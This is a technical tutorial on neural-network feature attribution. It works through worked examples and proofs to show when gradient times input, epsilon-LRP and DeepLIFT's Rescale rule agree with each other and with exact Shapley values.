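# DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input as one-pass approximations of Shapley values

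## Background: sharing a network's output among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a trained model's output for one input among the features of that input. The model here is a neural network, a function that turns a list of input values (pixels, blood measurements, the entries of a loan form) into an output such as the score of a class, using many adjustable numbers set by training on examples. Each feature receives a number called its *attribution*, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses a loan decision as an example. The attributions show how much each entry on the form influenced the decision on one applicant, and an entry's influence can vary from large to none between applicants.

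Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP all score each input's contribution by working backward through the network from its output. Researchers often judge these scores against Shapley values, which come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most networks, so it matters how closely the scores approximate them, and for which networks.

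### Units, gradients and backpropagation

A network consists of layers of units. Unit $j$ multiplies each output $x_i$ of the layer below by a weight $w_{ji}$, adds a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function $g$ to the sum:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j).$$

The sum $z_j$ is the unit's *pre-activation*. The most common choice of $g$ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU$(z) = \max(0, z)$. A ReLU with a positive pre-activation is active and has slope 1. With a negative pre-activation it is inactive, and its output and slope are both 0. Older networks and the gates of recurrent networks use the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which runs from 0 to 1, or tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. Both flatten out when $z$ is far from 0. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at $z = 0$ but about 0.00005 at $z = 10$, where the unit is *saturated* and hardly responds to changes in its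 input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that an inactive ReLU can still carry information, and that a sigmoid gate may matter a great deal at exactly the inputs where its slope is nearly 0.

The gradient of the output $f$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of which gives the rate at which $f$ changes when only $x_i$ changes. For two units in neighbouring layers, the derivative is $w_{ji}\,g'(z_j)$. For an input feature and an output many layers apart, the chain rule multiplies these factors along each path and adds up the results. The number of paths can grow exponentially with depth, but backpropagation avoids listing them by working down from the output one layer at a time and storing only the derivative of the output with respect to each unit. One forward pass to record the pre-activations and one backward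 pass give the derivatives for all input features. Most one-pass attribution methods use the same procedure and differ mainly in the factor they substitute for $g'(z_j)$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) worked out this view for epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

### Reference inputs and the Shapley value

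A feature's contribution depends on what the output would have been without it, but a network built for $n$ inputs cannot run on $n-1$. The usual solution is to use a second input $x'$, called the *reference input* or baseline, whose values stand for "feature absent". A *mixed input* takes the features in a set $S$ from the actual input $x$ and the rest from $x'$. For example, if $x = (3, 1)$ and $x' = (0, 0)$, the mixed input for $S = \{1\}$ is $(3, 0)$.

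The user has to choose the reference, and the choice changes the attributions. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use an all-zero image, since zero is the background. For DNA they use either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence itself. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use a linear model of height, weight and gender to show that attributions against an all-zero reference can depend on how the inputs are coded. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0; if male is coded as 1, it gets −10, even though the two models are equivalent and the man is the same. Using the mean of the data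 as the reference removes the discrepancy, but the reference person is then half male and half female. Many users instead average over a set of references, as DeepSHAP does.

With the reference fixed, let $v(S)$ be the network's output at the mixed input for $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

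where $N$ is the set of all features. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure. Start at the reference, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes at the moment feature $i$ switches. The average of that change over all $n!$ orders is $\phi_i$, and the fraction in front of the bracket is simply the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

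Shapley values satisfy four axioms:

- Dummy: a feature that never affects $f$ gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles in $f$, and equal values in both the input and the reference, get equal attributions.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

No other rule satisfies all four, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out the proof. This theorem does not quite settle which attributions are right, though people often cite it as if it did. It concerns the set function $v$, and there is more than one way to get a $v$ from a network. Sundararajan and Najmi show that one popular choice, the expected output given the known features, can give a large attribution to a feature that the model never uses.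 The single-reference version avoids this problem. It is also the natural standard for judging DeepLIFT, which likewise compares one input with one reference.

The last axiom is called *completeness* in the literature on gradient methods, *summation-to-delta* in the DeepLIFT paper, and *local accuracy* in Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The LRP literature has a similar notion, *conservation*, but *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) distributes the output $f(x)$ itself, not its difference from a reference output, so the two notions agree only where $f(x') = 0$.

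Completeness is a weak condition because it constrains only the sum of the features' shares, so a method can satisfy it and still divide the total badly. Giving the whole difference to the first feature satisfies it. Bach and colleagues give a less extreme example, a linear classifier with a sharing rule that produces the correct total but gives every feature the sign of the prediction, so no feature can ever count as evidence against the prediction.

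### A threshold unit worked by hand

Take a network of one unit, $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, at the input $(3, 1)$ with reference $(0, 0)$. There are four mixed inputs:

| Features at their actual value | Mixed input | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| both | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The two features can be switched in two orders. If $x_1$ switches first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 1 when $x_2$ switches, so $x_2$ gets credit for the whole change. In the other order, $x_1$ gets the credit. Averaging each feature's credit over the two orders gives exact Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to $f(3,1) - f(0,0) = 1$, as Shapley values must.

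The split is even, although $x_1$ is three times as large as $x_2$ and has the same weight, because neither feature does anything without the other and the calculation uses only the four outputs in the table. Size affects the split once a feature can cross the threshold alone. At the input $(5, 1)$, the outputs are 0, 2, 0 and 3. Feature $x_1$ adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2.5, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 0.5.

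The choice of reference matters just as much. If the reference is $(2, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, the original input $(3, 1)$ differs from it only in $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets the full output difference of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

### What exact values cost

The example took four evaluations of the network. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ mixed inputs, which is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. For the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, the count has 237 digits. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the practical limit at 20 to 25 features.

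For some models, including linear regression and decision trees, algorithms can avoid the enumeration and compute exact single-reference values in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove hardness results for several kinds of neural network that hold even with a single reference, the simplest variant they study. For recurrent ReLU networks the problem is coNP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would disprove a standard conjecture of complexity theory.

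Hardness results of this sort concern the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) try to exploit this in *Verified SHAP*. Their algorithm divides the sets $S$ into groups, each of which fixes some features as present and some as absent and leaves the others open. For each group, it computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the effect of switching feature $i$ from absent to present. It then weights these bounds by the group's share of the Shapley formula and adds them up to get lower and upper bounds on $\phi_i$. Splitting the groups further tightens these bounds until they meet. The algorithm finishes at the first step on a linear model, but still takes exponential time in the worst case. Boetius and colleagues report handling search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could, and they call the work a first step.

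Another option is sampling, which estimates Shapley values by averaging over randomly drawn feature orders. The estimate is unbiased, but Ancona and colleagues note that explaining a single input takes thousands of network evaluations as the number of features grows.

A single backward pass, by contrast, computes all the attributions together, so the number of passes does not rise with the number of features. The drawback is that its scores generally lack a direct interpretation, whereas a Shapley value is an average of output changes that anyone can reproduce by running the network on mixed inputs. Whether a backward-pass score is close to the Shapley value therefore has to be shown separately.

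### Local linearity

The main reason to hope that it might is a property of ReLU networks. Take one hidden layer with weight matrix $W$ and biases $b$, followed by an output with weights $u$ and bias $c$. For a given input, write $D$ for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

$$f(x) = u^\top D(Wx + b) + c = (u^\top D W)\,x + (u^\top D b + c).$$

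As long as the same units stay active, $D$ does not change, so $f$ is an *affine* function, meaning a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and its gradient $u^\top D W$ is the same at every point. With more layers, the gradient is a longer product of the same kind. The input space is divided into regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive units that occurs. The network is called *locally linear* because it is affine inside each region. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, describe such a network as a generator of functions, one per data point. Sigmoid and tanh networks have no such regions because their units curve almost everywhere, but they are nearly affine over a short enough distance.

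Shapley values are easy to compute for a function that is affine everywhere. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$, switching it from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ regardless of the other features' values. This change is the same whatever order the features are switched in, so it equals the Shapley value $\phi_i$. A single gradient computation gives every $w_i$.

This fails for the threshold unit, which has two regions separated by the line $x_1 + x_2 = 3$. On the active side the function is $x_1 + x_2 - 3$ with gradient $(1, 1)$, and on the other side it is 0 with gradient $(0, 0)$. Of the four mixed inputs, only $(3, 1)$ is on the active side; $(3, 0)$ is on the border. The gradient at $(3, 1)$ therefore comes from a formula that does not hold at the reference. Gradient times input returns 3 and 1 where the exact values are 0.5 and 0.5, because it uses the gradient from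 only one region, while Shapley values depend on every region that contains a mixed input.

### From LRP to DeepSHAP

Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015 as a set of constraints on how a prediction may flow back from layer to layer, with several rules that meet them. Shrikumar and colleagues followed in May 2016 with the first DeepLIFT preprint, where they also showed that LRP, without its small stabilising constant, reduces to gradient times input if the activation functions are piecewise linear and the biases count as inputs. Kindermans and colleagues proved this equivalence for networks with ReLUs and max-pooling in November 2016.

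The full DeepLIFT paper came out in April 2017 and added the RevealCancel rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues present as an improved approximation of Shapley values. In the SHAP paper of the same year, Lundberg and Lee argued that LRP, DeepLIFT and several other methods all produce additive attributions, and that the Shapley value is the only such attribution that meets their axioms. They also proposed Deep SHAP, which passes Shapley values through a network piece by piece. Chen, Lundberg and Lee reworked Deep SHAP between 2019 and 2022. Their 2021 version, described in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, averages over many comparisons, each with its own reference, instead of making a single comparison with an average input. It also extends the method to chains of models that include decision trees.

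## Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP: when they give the same scores

Gradient times input is the cheapest of the one-pass methods. The attribution of feature $i$ is its partial derivative at the actual input, multiplied by its value:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The method needs only the ordinary forward and backward passes, which deep learning libraries already provide because training depends on them.

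Researchers first multiplied the gradient by the input because the heatmaps looked sharper. Ancona and colleagues give a better reason, using a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient, $(1.05, 10)$, helps the investor decide where to put the next dollar, since it shows that the second investment returns more per dollar. Multiplying the gradient by the input shows how much each investment contributed to the final capital. If the investor put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the products are \$105,000 and \$10,000, which add up to the final \$115,000.

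In a nonlinear network the products are only estimates of such contributions. A first-order Taylor expansion around $x$, evaluated at the all-zero input, gives

$$f(0) \approx f(x) + \sum_i (0 - x_i)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that reading the scores as a division of $f(x)$ ignores $f(0)$ and the remainder of the expansion. The remainder is reliably small only close to $x$.

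Gradient times input therefore has an implicit reference input of all zeros, which the user never chooses. A feature whose value is 0 always gets an attribution of 0, so the scores depend on how the data are scaled. Kindermans and colleagues scaled images of handwritten digits from 0 to 1, so the background pixels were 0 and got attributions of 0. Ancona and colleagues scaled the same kind of image from −1 to 1, which puts the reference at mid-grey, so the background can receive attributions of either sign. Noise has a similar effect. When Kindermans and colleagues added Gaussian noise to their digits, the gradient-times-input heatmap got worse as the noise grew, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. The noise-free heatmap had looked crisp partly because the background gradients were multiplied by zero.

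### The epsilon-LRP rule

LRP looks quite different, since its rule contains no derivatives. It gives every unit a score called *relevance*, starting with $R = f(x)$ for the output under study and 0 for any other outputs. Write $z_{ji} = w_{ji}x_i$ for the term that unit $i$ adds to the pre-activation $z_j$ of a unit $j$ in the layer above. Each unit $j$ passes its relevance down in proportion to these terms, and each unit $i$ adds up what it receives:

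$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ji}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ji} + b_j.$$

The small positive constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from 0. Bach and colleagues introduced it because a unit's messages can otherwise grow without limit as $z_j$ approaches 0.

At $(3, 1)$, the threshold unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ from earlier has a pre-activation and output of 1, so it has a relevance of 1 to pass down. With a negligible $\epsilon$, $x_1$ gets $3/1 \times 1 = 3$ and $x_2$ gets $1/1 \times 1 = 1$, the same scores that gradient times input gave. They add up to 4, although the output is 1, because the bias gets a share of $-3/1 \times 1 = -3$.

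The agreement survives a second layer. Consider

$$f = 3h_1 - h_2 + 4h_3 + 1,$$

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2 + 1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 3x_2).$$

At the input $(2, 1)$ the hidden units output 2, 2 and 0, and $f = 6 - 2 + 0 + 1 = 5$. The output unit splits its relevance of 5 in proportion to these four terms, so the hidden units get 6, −2 and 0, and the output bias gets 1. The hidden units then pass on their shares:

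| Hidden unit | Relevance | Pre-activation | To $x_1$ | To $x_2$ | To its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 6 | 2 | 12 | −3 | −3 |
| $h_2$ | −2 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 14 | −6 | −4 |

The chain rule gives $\partial f/\partial x_1 = 3\cdot 2 + (-1)(-1) = 7$ and $\partial f/\partial x_2 = 3\cdot(-1) + (-1)\cdot 3 = -6$. Multiplying by the input values 2 and 1 gives 14 and −6 again.

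### Proof of the equivalence

Ancona and colleagues prove a more general result, from which the ReLU case follows. Let $\tilde\partial f/\partial x_i$ stand for the number that backpropagation produces if it uses the ratio $g(z)/z$ at every nonlinearity in place of the slope $g'(z)$. If $\epsilon$ is negligible and the denominators include the biases, then every unit in every layer has relevance

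$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\tilde\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The proof is by induction, working down from the output.

1. The output unit $c$ has relevance $R_c = f(x) = g(z_c)$. A unit $j$ in the layer directly below therefore gets
$$R_j = \frac{w_{cj}x_j}{z_c}\,g(z_c) = x_j\cdot w_{cj}\,\frac{g(z_c)}{z_c},$$
and the factor after $x_j$ is the modified derivative $\tilde\partial f/\partial x_j$.

2. Suppose the claim holds for all units $i$ of some layer. A unit $k$ one layer further down gets
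$$R_k = \sum_i \frac{w_{ik}x_k}{z_i}\,R_i = \sum_i \frac{w_{ik}x_k}{z_i}\;x_i\,\frac{\tilde\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_k\sum_i w_{ik}\,\frac{g(z_i)}{z_i}\,\frac{\tilde\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$
The last step uses $x_i = g(z_i)$. The remaining sum is the chain rule with ratios in place of slopes, so it equals $\tilde\partial f/\partial x_k$, and the claim holds for this layer too.

Repeating the second step carries the claim down to the input features.

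For a ReLU, the ratio $g(z)/z$ and the slope $g'(z)$ are equal. Both are 1 when the unit is active, because $g(z) = z$, and 0 when it is inactive, because $g(z) = 0$. (Neither is defined at $z = 0$, but the unit's relevance is then 0, and software conventionally sets the slope to 0.) The modified derivative is therefore the ordinary one, and epsilon-LRP becomes gradient times input.

The two proofs from 2016 are simpler. Shrikumar and colleagues follow relevance through two layers, where the output of a middle-layer unit appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. Kindermans and colleagues use an induction like the one above. Ancona and colleagues added the ratio $g(z)/z$, which lets us describe what epsilon-LRP computes when the units are not ReLUs.

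The cancellation also explains why numerical instability is not a serious problem in ReLU networks. The relevance of an active ReLU contains the unit's own output, $z_j$, as a factor, which cancels the division by $z_j$ even when $z_j$ is tiny. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that gradient times input needs no stabiliser, because it gives the $\epsilon = 0$ scores without computing any fraction.

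### Epsilon, biases and pooling

The proof lets $\epsilon$ go to zero, but LRP implementations need a specific value. With a positive $\epsilon$, an active ReLU with pre-activation $z$ passes on a fraction $z/(z+\epsilon)$ of the relevance it would otherwise pass on. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, this fraction is 99% for a pre-activation of 1 and half for a pre-activation of 0.01. The fractions multiply from layer to layer, and the scores shrink towards 0 as $\epsilon$ becomes very large.

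Biases usually matter more. Bach and colleagues show that, without $\epsilon$, the relevance a unit passes to its inputs adds up to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$. For the threshold unit that factor is $1 + 3 = 4$. A unit that fires in spite of a negative bias therefore hands out more relevance than it has. Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which makes the accounting exact for any ReLU network with a linear output:

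$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

In the two-layer example, this is $5 = (14 - 6) + (-4 + 1)$. The features' scores alone are guaranteed to add up to the output only if all the biases are zero. Arras and colleagues suggest setting the biases to zero to test whether an LRP implementation is correct.

Leaving the biases out of the denominators restores the sum, but the scores no longer equal gradient times input, and the instability of small denominators returns. The threshold unit then divides by $3 + 1 = 4$ and gives its inputs 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. The two-layer network gives 15 and −10, which add up to 5. The instability appears in the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ at $(1, 1)$. Its pre-activation is 1, but its two input terms cancel, so the rule without the bias divides by 0. With the bias included, the scores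 are 1 and −1.

Bach and colleagues also allow keeping the bias in the denominator and giving its share to the inputs afterwards, which requires choosing how to divide it. Splitting the share equally in the threshold example changes $(3, 1)$ to $(1.5, -0.5)$, so $x_2$ now appears to count against an output it helped produce.

Two more conditions concern particular layers:

- A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, so its gradient is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. LRP agrees only if it sends all of the unit's relevance to the winner.
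- Relevance has to start from a linear output. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend using the pre-activation of a final sigmoid or softmax (the function that turns class scores into probabilities). If the computation starts from a sigmoid output of 0.982 instead, where the pre-activation is 4, the ratio is about 0.25 and the slope about 0.018, and the LRP scores come out 14 times as large as gradient times input.

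The equivalence does not hold for LRP's alpha-beta and z-plus rules. These rules treat positive and negative terms differently, so they change more than the factor at the nonlinearity.

### Agreement with each other and with Shapley values

Under these conditions the ReLU identity is exact at every input. It relies on no linear approximation, because it compares two backward passes at the same point and never asks what the network does elsewhere. Shapley values depend on what the network does at the mixed inputs, so the identity says nothing about them. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference, three small networks give:

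| Network and input | Both one-pass methods | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ at (3, 1) | 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The two-layer network at (2, 1) | 14, −6 | 13, −8 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.45, −0.45 |

The last network comes from *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* by Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023). In their example, $x_1$ is chest pain, $x_2$ is the observation that the pain worsens with breathing, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. The second symptom cancels the effect of the first and switches the unit off, so both methods score both symptoms as irrelevant. In the multilayer perceptrons they examined (plain layered networks like the ones above), they found that on average 49% of the neurons were involved in conflicts like this that gradient-based methods miss.

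The two-layer network comes closest, and its remaining error is easy to trace. It outputs 0 at $(0, 0)$, 18 at $(2, 0)$, −3 at $(0, 1)$ and 5 at $(2, 1)$. The features contribute 18 and −3 on their own, which add up to 15, but together they produce 5. The difference of −10 is an *interaction*, an effect that occurs only when both features are present. The Shapley value splits it equally between them, which gives $18 - 5 = 13$ and $-3 - 5 = -8$.

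Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) use this decomposition to compare methods in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They put gradient times input and epsilon-LRP in the same class because both in effect replace the network with a linear model and give each feature one first-order term. Neither method divides interactions among the features involved.

### Sigmoid, softplus and GELU

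Outside ReLU networks, the two methods give different scores, and the gap depends on how far $g(z)/z$ is from $g'(z)$, where $g$ is the activation function and $z$ is its input. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of ReLU. GELU, which is common in transformers (the architecture behind current language models), multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

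| Function | $z$ | Ratio $g(z)/z$, used by epsilon-LRP | Slope $g'(z)$, used by gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | −0.01 | −49.75 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 69.8 | 0.50 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| GELU | 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| GELU | −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

Sigmoid and softplus cause problems for epsilon-LRP because they are not 0 at $z = 0$. The ratio of output to $z$ grows without limit in magnitude as $z$ approaches 0, and it changes sign there even though both functions are increasing. Take a sigmoid unit with pre-activation $x_1 - x_2$ at $(1.01, 1)$. Its output is about 0.5025, but epsilon-LRP with a negligible $\epsilon$ gives the inputs scores of about 50.8 and −50.3, which are far too large for a unit whose output always lies between 0 and 1. Gradient times input gives about 0.25 and −0.25, and the exact Shapley values against $(0,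 0)$ are about 0.23 and −0.23. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 halves the LRP scores, so their size depends more on the stabiliser than on the network.

Ancona and colleagues saw this failure in trained networks. They trained digit classifiers with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus units, and all of them learned the task, with test accuracies between 97.9% and 99.1%. With sigmoid and softplus, epsilon-LRP did not produce meaningful attributions, and its scores were concentrated on a few pixels. They speculate that the exploding ratio is the cause, and the one-unit example shows that it can by itself produce such scores. The result is consistent with Bach and colleagues' original argument for the rule, which they made for tanh and ReLU because both are 0 at 0.

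The sigmoid's problem also depends on how one writes the network. Since $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = 0.5 + 0.5\tanh(z/2)$, one can move the constant 0.5 into a bias added after the unit without changing any output. The ratio at $z = 0.01$ then falls from 50 to 0.25, and the LRP scores in the example shrink to about 0.25 and −0.25, a factor of about 200 for the same function.

Tanh does not need this correction. For any smooth function with $g(0) = 0$, the ratio $g(z)/z$ equals the average slope between 0 and $z$, and it tends to the slope at 0 as $z$ approaches 0. At $z = 2$, where tanh is nearly flat, the average slope is 0.48 and the local slope is only 0.07, so epsilon-LRP still gives credit for the increase between 0 and 2. In a network without biases, using this average slope makes epsilon-LRP identical to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with an all-zero reference.

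GELU is also 0 at 0, so its ratio $g(z)/z$ stays bounded near 0, but at $z = -1$ the ratio and the slope have opposite signs. Calling the library's gradient function on an unmodified transformer therefore does not give LRP scores. Arras and colleagues rewrite each activation as $z \cdot [g(z)/z]$ and treat the bracket as a constant in the backward pass. The network's output stays the same, and gradient times input on the rewritten network gives the LRP scores. For a variant of LRP designed for transformers, they found this approach 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly at each layer.

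They also compared LRP with plain gradient times input on sentences in which a language model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so the evidence should lie in the verb's subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) belonged to the subject in 69% of cases with LRP and 37% with gradient times input, against 24% for random scores. On GPT-2 small the figures were 74%, 26% and 28%, so gradient times input did no better than chance. The gap can't be attributed to the activation functions alone, because the LRP version in the test also treats attention weights and part of the normalisation as constants.

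## The Rescale rule: finite differences in place of gradients

Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP depend only on what the network does at the actual input, and at a saturated unit they can miss an effect completely. Take the network

$$y = 1 - h, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2),$$

which computes a logical OR when the inputs are 0 or 1. At $(0, 0)$ the hidden unit outputs 1, so $y = 0$. At $(1, 1)$ its pre-activation is −1, so it outputs 0 and $y = 1$. The inputs have raised the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $(1, 1)$ is zero and gradient times input gives $(0, 0)$. Epsilon-LRP also gives $(0, 0)$, because all of the relevance goes to the output's bias.

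Shrikumar and colleagues use this network to motivate DeepLIFT. They point out that removing one input at a time does no better, since either input alone keeps $y$ at 1. The exact Shapley values against $(0, 0)$ are 0.5 and 0.5, because the input that switches first gets credit for the whole change, and each input is first in one of the two orderings.

Their second example is a single unit with a large negative bias, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. Gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0 for any $x$ below 10. At $x = 10.01$ the score jumps to 10.01, although the output has only risen to 0.01. The bias gets a score of −10, which accounts for the difference.

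Jumps like this also appear in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA to detect the binding sites of two proteins, then compared each candidate site's score with how closely the site matched the protein's known pattern. With gradient times input, the scores rose suddenly at a certain match strength and hardly changed above it, so some weak matches scored too high.

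### Multipliers and their chain rule

DeepLIFT compares two runs of the network, one on the actual input and one on the reference input. For any unit $t$, write $t'$ for its value in the reference run and $\Delta t = t - t'$ for the change between runs. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the units of an earlier layer, DeepLIFT gives each a contribution $C_{x_i t}$ to the change in $t$, and these contributions must satisfy completeness:

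$$\sum_i C_{x_i t} = \Delta t.$$

The *multiplier* is the contribution divided by the change that made it,

$$m_{x_i t} = \frac{C_{x_i t}}{\Delta x_i}.$$

The multiplier resembles a partial derivative, but over a finite change instead of an infinitesimal one, so a contribution can be nonzero even where the derivative is 0.

Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as derivatives. If the $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which feed a unit $t$, then

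$$m_{x_i t} = \sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j t}.$$

This chain rule is a definition, so it needs a check that the resulting contributions still add up. Suppose they do at each of the two steps, so that $\sum_i m_{x_i y_j}\Delta x_i = \Delta y_j$ for every $j$, and $\sum_j m_{y_j t}\Delta y_j = \Delta t$. Then

$$\sum_i m_{x_i t}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j t}\sum_i m_{x_i y_j}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j t}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta t.$$

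The first equality swaps the order of summation, and the other two use the assumptions. Repeating the argument one layer at a time gives completeness for the whole network.

The proof holds however a layer divides its change among its inputs, as long as the shares add up.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

DeepLIFT uses two rules for ordinary layers. The Linear rule handles weighted sums. If $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels and never receives a score. This leaves $\Delta z = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$. Each input contributes $w_i\,\Delta x_i$, so its multiplier is the weight $w_i$.

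The Rescale rule handles nonlinear functions of a single input, $y = g(z)$. Since $z$ is the only input, completeness requires it to receive the full change in $y$, and the multiplier has to be

$$m_{zy} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{g(z) - g(z')}{z - z'}.$$

Together, the two rules assign input $i$ of a unit the fraction $w_i\,\Delta x_i/\Delta z$ of the unit's output change. This proportional split is the heuristic part of the method, since completeness does not require it.

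For a ReLU, the ratio is the share of the interval between $z'$ and $z$ that lies above 0. Like the slope, it is 1 if the unit is active in both runs and 0 if it is inactive in both. The ratio and the slope differ only if the unit is active in one run and inactive in the other. The threshold unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ goes from $z' = -3$ to $z = 1$ at the input $(3, 1)$, and a quarter of that interval is above 0, so its ratio is 1/4.

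More generally, the ratio is the average slope of $g$ between $z'$ and $z$, so its size can't exceed the steepest slope of $g$. That limit is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 0.25 for the sigmoid. Rescale therefore avoids the exploding scores of epsilon-LRP. For the sigmoid unit with pre-activation $x_1 - x_2$ at $(1.01, 1)$, epsilon-LRP gave about 50.8 and −50.3, while Rescale with reference $(0, 0)$ gives about 0.25 and −0.25.

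### Computing the scores

The full procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the network on the reference input and store every pre-activation and output.
2. Do the same for the actual input.
3. At each nonlinearity, divide the change in output by the change in pre-activation. If the latter is close to 0, use the slope of the function instead.
4. Run backpropagation from the output under study, with these ratios in place of the slopes. Linear and convolutional layers keep their usual gradients.
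5. Multiply the result for each feature by $x_i - x'_i$.

Ancona and colleagues prove that steps 4 and 5 reproduce DeepLIFT's definition. A programmer can therefore implement it by overriding the gradient of each activation function in a standard library and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

Step 3 makes an exception for tiny $\Delta z$ because the ratio then divides one difference of nearly equal numbers by another, and rounding errors can dominate the result. Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient in such cases because the ratio tends to the derivative as $\Delta z$ goes to 0.

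Setting the multiplier to 0 when $\Delta z = 0$ would also keep the total correct, but it would miss the effects of inputs that cancel each other. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ has a pre-activation of 1 at both the input $(1, 1)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$, so $\Delta z = 0$. Using the slope of 1 as the multiplier gives scores of 1 and −1, which are the exact Shapley values, while a multiplier of 0 would give both inputs a score of 0.

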